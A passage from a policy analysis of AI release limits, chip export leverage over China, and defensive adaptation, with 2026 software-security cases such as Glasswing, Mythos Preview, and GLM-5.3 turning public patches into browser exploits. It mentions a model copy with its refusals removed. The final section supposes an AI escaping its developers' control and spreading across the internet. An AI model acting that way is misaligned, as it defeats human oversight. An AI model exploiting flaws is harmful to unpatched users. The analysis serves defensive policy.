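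The tightest constraint on Huawei at present is high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Huawei stockpiled foreign memory in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much as China's entire supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. But Nvidia's advantage in memory supply should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, so this constraint will weaken.

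Finished chips are a weaker chokepoint than memory or lithography machines, because there are millions of them and each one works anywhere. Rented chips are easier to control than sold ones, because the data centre stays outside China and its owner can stop serving a customer. A developer has similar control over a hosted model, but loses it once the weights are published.

The rental rule has a large gap if the goal is to stop misuse. It depends on where a customer is headquartered and how much compute it uses, and a criminal who rents ten chips through a European company is far below the limit. To catch him, cloud companies would have to verify customers' identities and look for signs of abuse, and even then he could move to a host that didn't. Governments can use chip controls against well-resourced states and companies, but they need other measures against small groups.

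The rule could also cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027, according to a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by Technopolis News. Nvidia replied that demand for its newer chips elsewhere would make up for the loss. If so, American companies would bear little of the cost, and the chips that Chinese companies can no longer rent would go to other customers.

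### Chips as a bargaining tool

Washington could use chips to bargain for longer hold times. It could offer licences for finished chips, permission to rent chips abroad, or memory and manufacturing machines. It could also threaten to tighten the controls. China has reason to care. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

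The American government has offered H200s, and Beijing has turned most of them down. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than rely on better Nvidia hardware. A government that refuses such chips when they are for sale is unlikely to restrict its developers to get them. It might be more willing to do so for manufacturing machines, which would help it become independent, but selling those would permanently weaken the American position.

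Chinese companies want the chips more than their government does. Moonshot had to turn away customers in July for lack of capacity, and other companies accepted every H200 they could import. An offer to the companies might therefore work even if Beijing would reject one made to it. Under the November rule, foreign data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Washington could grant one on condition that the customer lets independent evaluators test its models before it publishes the weights. Beijing could forbid its companies to accept, as it has restricted their imports, but it would then be cutting off compute they already use.

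Whether Washington can use its leverage more than once depends on what it offers. It can't take back chips once they are sold, but it can withdraw permission to rent them if a developer breaks its promise. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) makes it harder for Chinese companies to get advanced chips without accepting the offer, because it confirms that their subsidiaries abroad also need licences to buy them.

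Selling chips can also offset part of a deal's benefit. Suppose Beijing agreed to take the 600,000 H200s and in return made its developers withhold dangerous weights for three months longer. An H200 has the same raw speed as an H100, so the chips would add about a third to the 1.9 million H100-equivalents that Huawei's 2026 output and foreign rentals provide. If Chinese training runs grew by the same proportion, developers would reach a fixed capability nearly two months earlier at the sixfold rate, so the deal would delay open availability by little more than one month. This probably overstates the speedup, because it leaves out the chips that China already had and assumes that developers use the new ones mainly for training.

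A larger sale would do more damage to the American lead. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in a single year would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. No plausible hold on a few models would justify such a sale to someone who wants to preserve that lead, which Amodei's plan for slowing down depends on.

The United States has so far used chips to bargain for things other than restraint on model releases. The H200 arrangement included a 25% tariff for the American government. SemiAnalysis reports that after an earlier resumption of Nvidia sales, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the sales had been necessary to restart Chinese shipments of materials that American supply chains need. So China has leverage too, and Washington may have to use some of its chip licences to keep those materials coming, which it then can't use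 to obtain restraint on model releases.

Threats have a different drawback, because they encourage China to replace American suppliers. Huawei is on course to make nearly twice as many AI chips in 2026 as in 2025, but limits on memory and manufacturing mean replacement will take years. American leverage should last until about 2030 if it depends only on what China can make. It could run out sooner if Beijing is willing to accept weaker AI in the meantime, as its refusal of the H200s suggests.

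Washington now has leverage over third countries as well. Countries such as Malaysia and Brazil need US licences for advanced chips, and the United States could ask in return that their data centres check customers or refuse to host open-weight models that fail a safety test. This would bring some hosts outside the United States and China under common rules. Those countries could turn to Huawei instead, but it will have few chips to spare for the next few years.

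## Whether domestic adaptation can carry the load

If release limits and chip controls can't keep a capability from spreading, a country can still try to reduce the harm it does. Software security is the best test of how far that can go. In 2026, Anthropic built a model that could find and exploit serious flaws, and selected defenders used it for several months before Z.ai published the weights of a comparable one.

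### The head start

At the start of 2026, AI was much better at finding flaws in software than at exploiting them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. In several hundred trials, the model managed to turn only two of them into attacks, and only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections. The researchers thought this gave defenders the advantage, but they didn't expect it to last.

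On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits on its own, and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. These partners build or maintain software that many others rely on, so fixing their code also protects people who never use the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

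Mozilla, which develops Firefox, has published the most detailed results. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that it fixed 423 security bugs in April. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* puts the total for the previous 14 months at about 420. That fits Mozilla's chart, which shows 20 to 30 fixes a month in 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March 2026. Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, found 271 of the bugs fixed in Firefox 150 and roughly 37 fixed in other releases that month, or nearly three-quarters of April's total.

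Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Most would not have been enough on their own to take over a computer, because Firefox has several layers of protection and an attacker usually has to get through all of them. The 423 fixes therefore prevented far fewer than 423 possible attacks.

Mozilla also needed tools and people, not just access to the model. In the preceding months it had built a system that ran publicly available models on its code, tested each suspected bug automatically and discarded the false ones. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla could swap it in. Even then, more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

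Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. A serious bug took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly. Meanwhile, businesses used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read an outsider's report.

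### What attackers learn from a fix

A published fix protects only the people who have installed it. Attackers can study it to find the flaw and work out how to break into computers that still run the old version. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap.

The gap used to be less dangerous because few experts could work backwards from a fix, and it took them a long time. The 2017 WannaCry attack, which disabled computers around the world, came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws.

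*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in June, tested how much AI shortens this work. The researchers gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites. The model built working exploits from eight of them, the first in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, whereas Firefox users had waited a median of 19 days for these fixes to reach them. Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, built two when the researchers switched off its safeguards. All these exploits worked against the engine alone, which is easier to compromise than the whole browser.

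The same study tested 21 patches for Microsoft Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to lead to attacks. The model could trigger 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one. Companies that use such ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

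In October an open-weight model did similar work against the full Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, given only the information that was public when each version came out, compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October before users had the relevant fixes. The attacks could have stolen files and saved passwords from anyone who visited the attacker's page. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work.

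This would have been harder for an ordinary criminal than the $1,000 suggests. Ament and colleagues, who work for Epoch AI, spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preparing and testing their set-up. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. But the preparation is a one-off cost, and a group that shared its set-up could spare others most of it.

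Faster exploits can leave users at risk for longer. If users wait *w* days for a fix and attackers need *e* days to build an exploit from it, users are at risk for *w* − *e* days, or not at all if *e* is larger. The table compares an exploit that takes a month with one that takes two days, the limit that Ament and colleagues set for GLM-5.3.

| Wait for the fix | Days at risk if an exploit takes 30 days | Days at risk if an exploit takes 2 days |
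|---|---|---|
| 90 days (a device updated every quarter) | 60 | 88 |
| 19 days (the median Firefox patch in the June study) | 0 | 17 |
| 11 days (Windows computers that Microsoft's update service forces to restart) | 0 | 9 |
| 7 days (a weekly release) | 0 | 5 |

Firefox and Chrome have both moved to weekly updates, which is very fast for the industry but still leaves users at risk for most of each week if attackers have a model as capable as GLM-5.3. A longer adaptation buffer doesn't remove this problem by itself, because every new fix starts another period of risk. The extra time helps only if software companies use it to change how they publish and install fixes.

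### Black October

In October 2026, disclosures of serious software flaws came so quickly that people in the industry called the month "Black October". *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reported that one of the flaws, PHP2Shell, had gone unnoticed for about a decade in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Another was in GitLab, which companies use to store and build their software. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) described defenders struggling with attacks, new flaws and false alarms all at once.

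Disclosing a flaw can be good news, since developers can then repair it. But some firms also counted many more break-ins. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps organisations recover from attacks, counted three times as many in October as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Cybersecurity Response Capacity Tightens as October Incident Volumes Rise* (2026). Other firms' counts were close to the previous year's, so Sygnia's figures may not be typical.

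On 29 October, Sygnia ran out of capacity and turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports that Sygnia received calls at about the same time from a client in Asia, an American company hit by ransomware, a cryptocurrency company and several European businesses.

The surge came about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, but the timing is weak evidence that open-weight models caused it. Attackers could also have used hosted models, and defenders' own tools were finding flaws at a record rate.

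Before the surge, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had leaked in April. He expected more break-ins, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change. His evidence was that little seemed to have happened in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by this view but was nervous about it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability. He still thought people were good at muddling through, and noted that finding a flaw is only one step in a successful attack. Someone who can exploit Firefox, for example, also has to get victims to visit the right page.

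Lambert's original comparison leaves out what defenders did between April and August. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mozilla had fixed hundreds of flaws that Mythos Preview could find, and other Glasswing partners had been repairing their software for more than four months. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened if attackers had got such a model in April. But most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still unpatched, and no general collapse followed. That supports Lambert's view that some warnings were exaggerated.

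He also saw the strain on incident responders as a sign that the system was working. That is fair as long as responders can still help every company that asks, but Sygnia turned companies away.

### The slowest step

By November, far more flaws had been found than fixed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, and Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the count from May.

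| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day but patched only about three. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the roughly 3,200 reports that nobody outside had checked may be mistaken.

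Reporting flaws is also a bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 of those had reached the maintainers. Each confirmed flaw needs a careful report, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to send them all. Once a maintainer publishes a patch, users still have to install it, and these figures don't measure whether they do.

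Suppose defenders have *t* days before attackers get an equivalent model, and that they can find *f* flaws a day, verify *v* and repair *m*. The number they repair in time is roughly:

*t* × the smallest of *f*, *v* and *m*

A better model raises *f*, but this makes no difference if *m* is the smallest. At three repairs a day, an extra month of buffer allows about 100 more repairs. If maintainers could repair flaws as fast as reports arrived, the same month would allow about 640 more. The defenders' slowest step matters more than the length of the buffer, because a country can seldom make the buffer several times longer but may be able to make that step several times faster.

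Some security professionals think the programme has achieved very little. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses a separate list that Anthropic publishes. In November, that list showed only 217 flaws as fixed, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also tracked 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It sees this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But attackers would also have had little chance to exploit the flaws if defenders fixed them first, so the low figure doesn't show whether the danger was exaggerated.

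VulnCheck's complaint about false alarms is stronger. The developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automated scanner because they did not describe vulnerabilities. They confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had yet to assess nine. Sending volunteers unchecked findings takes up time they need for repairs.

More than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings had also turned out to be duplicates, up from two in September. Part of the increase may come from Anthropic updating its list in large batches, but it also fits the company's explanation for changing its disclosure rules in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, Anthropic will therefore give developers 30 days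 instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the details.

The shorter deadline pushes developers to act before an attacker finds the same flaw. But if a volunteer can't keep up, Anthropic may publish the flaw sooner, while it is still unfixed. The company will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure.

### What adaptation alone would require

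Some defences work whether a dangerous model comes from Anthropic, Z.ai or an unknown developer. A country that relied on adaptation alone would need enough of these defences in place before a capability spread, and would have to keep improving them as models improved.

In software, the most urgent task is to shorten the patch gap. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them, and then ship them faster. Xiao and colleagues also recommend reducing the number of bugs, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Such changes have worked at Mozilla, which once redesigned part of Firefox to block a whole type of attack. Mythos Preview and other models later tried that type of attack repeatedly and failed, although nobody had patched the possible flaws one by one.

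Many important systems can't change quickly. Medical devices and factory controls often have fixed maintenance dates, and some can accept updates only from their manufacturer. Their owners need other protections that don't require anyone to find the flaw first, such as separating the devices from the internet and keeping logs to detect break-ins.

A country has to build its capacity for incident response before people need it. If it has enough experts to help 100 victims a month and 300 ask for help in one month, 200 have to wait or cope alone. A private firm has little reason to pay idle staff in quiet months so that it can handle a surge. A government could pay for a reserve, as it pays for fire crews between fires, and decide in advance who gets help first, such as whether hospitals come before cryptocurrency exchanges.

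For biological weapons, the equivalent of a patch is often a control on materials. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. But an attacker will look for a company that doesn't screen, so the supplier with the weakest screening matters most, just as the most permissive developer does for open weights. A country can reduce this problem by requiring its laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen, though a criminal would ignore the rule.

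Failures in DNA screening are easier to correct than failed release limits, because a published model can't be recalled. A DNA synthesis company that misses a dangerous sequence can improve its screening and refuse the next order. Adaptive measures often have this advantage, which is a good reason to invest in them even when a release limit might work.

Finding and fixing software flaws costs money. Anthropic offers maintainers of critical open-source projects free scans, and some of them six months' free use of its models. That makes finding flaws cheaper, but the maintainers' main shortage is time. Larger companies can pay their own engineers, as Mozilla did. Volunteer projects would need governments or the companies that rely on their code to pay people to review reports and write fixes.

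Adaptation is partly a domestic policy, but some of its most useful results are international public goods, which countries have reasons to leave to others. Suppose a country pays $10 million to secure a widely used library, which prevents $50 million of damage, a tenth of it at home. The country loses $5 million, although the world gains $40 million. Release limits have the same problem. Local work such as incident response is easier to justify to taxpayers.

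Adaptation requires domestic action, although critics of release limits sometimes treat it as the default because no foreign developer has to agree to it. If a government does nothing, capable models still spread, but repairs happen only if somebody has the money, staff and authority to make them. Abandoning release limits doesn't help an overwhelmed maintainer fix flaws faster. Kapoor and Narayanan call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, which gives little reason to expect it to develop on its own.

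### Why the best results needed restricted access

The strongest defensive results of 2026 came while attackers lacked the defenders' best tool. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, Mozilla would have had it just as early, but each fix Mozilla published would have helped attackers with the same model break into browsers that had not yet updated. The June study suggests they could have turned some of those fixes into exploits within hours. Withholding the model made it much safer for Mozilla to publish hundreds of fixes at once.

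The head start of a little under five months was also long enough to be useful. Fasano and colleagues describe gaining that time as the purpose of the programme. They work for Anthropic and have an interest in the programme's success, but Mozilla's figures support them in at least one important case.

Adaptation alone would have given up this advantage. A release limit without Glasswing would have kept the model from attackers for just as long but left Firefox's bugs unfixed. Most of the benefit came from combining the two, so a government would be wrong to treat restriction and adaptation as alternatives in this case.

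There are good objections to how Anthropic chose who got access. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai used GLM-5.3's launch to argue that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and small security teams, and not be controlled by a few companies with closed models. Many defenders outside Glasswing had to wait. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic later extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but most people who maintain software were still left out.

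Open weights have helped some defenders. Ament and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to find the unpublished Firefox flaw that Mozilla then fixed. Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model after the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic who calls this claim overstated. In principle, a defence can spread as easily as an attack, but other organisations need the staff to install it.

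The objection therefore supports wider staged access more than immediate publication. A developer could begin with the companies whose code reaches the most people, then add smaller teams as soon as they can use the model safely. If it waited until every small team had access, the head start would shrink or an open-weight rival would arrive first. Stopping at 50 large partners would improve their software but leave weaker projects easy to attack.

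In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the blogger jyn (2026) argued in September that little time was left because GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of Z.ai's model, can run on hardware that costs $5,000 to $15,000. Others had already published a copy with its refusals removed. jyn also wanted defenders to use the stronger closed models to repair as much software as they could in the time left, but this form of adaptation still depends on defenders having better models than most attackers.

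### Where adaptation falls short

Countries with few security experts benefit from some of this work without paying for it. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, a user in a poor country gets the same update as one in California. But somebody still has to install fixes on that country's hospital systems and electricity networks, some of which run software its makers no longer support. If Sygnia has to turn away paying customers, a small government with no contract is unlikely to get help in a crisis.

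Release limits don't solve this problem either. A country without its own AI industry has no leading developer to restrain, and an American limit on foreign access might keep useful defensive models from its hospitals. Such a country can gain time if the countries with leading developers withhold dangerous models and share the resulting fixes, but this leaves it dependent on their decisions. Rich countries could reduce that dependence by paying for experts and including foreign hospitals and power companies in staged access.

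Harm also crosses borders. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike documented a set of intrusions that targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. A well-defended bank can still lose service when attackers break into a foreign supplier, and an epidemic that starts in a country with poor disease surveillance can spread before anyone notices. Purely domestic adaptation can limit the damage at home, but it can't fix the vulnerabilities abroad where the harm begins. A purely domestic release limit has the same limitation if the dangerous model comes from abroad.

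Biology is a harder case than software because some countermeasures take so long and because deaths are irreversible, while lost data can often be restored from a backup. Mozilla can ship a fix within a week. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine in December. Although that was exceptionally fast, millions of people had already caught the disease, and making and distributing the vaccines took much longer.

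A three-month American hold might add nine days to six weeks of delay, which would do little to help develop a vaccine that takes most of a year. Such a short delay helps most where defenders can act quickly, as in software, and least where adaptation is slow. In biology, it could give a government time to close a gap in DNA screening or warn hospitals, but not to develop a new treatment.

That is a reason to want stronger restrictions on dangerous biological capabilities, including an agreement with China and the removal of harmful material from training data. It is also a reason to begin defensive work that takes a long time, such as stockpiling protective equipment and improving ventilation, before any model makes it urgent. If a government expects restrictions and defenses to each fail some of the time, it has more reason to use both.

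Arguments for adaptation usually assume that a person uses a model to cause harm, so police can deter that person and companies can block the attack. An AI system that acted against its developers' wishes might not respond to punishment, and it could look for another route each time defenders closed one. Toner makes an exception for this kind of loss of control in her case for adaptation. Better software security would still help, because a system trying to spread across the internet would find fewer machines to break into. But nobody knows how much protection that would give against a system more capable than the people defending against it.

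A release limit might not help at all if the danger is that a developer loses control of its model, because that can happen on the developer's own servers before it has offered the model to anyone. The limit would prevent strangers from running copies without supervision, which is useful if the model is dangerous mainly when careless people use it. To reduce the risk inside the leading companies, governments would have to slow or supervise development itself, as Amodei proposes. If a foreign developer refused to do the same, the country would have only the defenses it had built by then.
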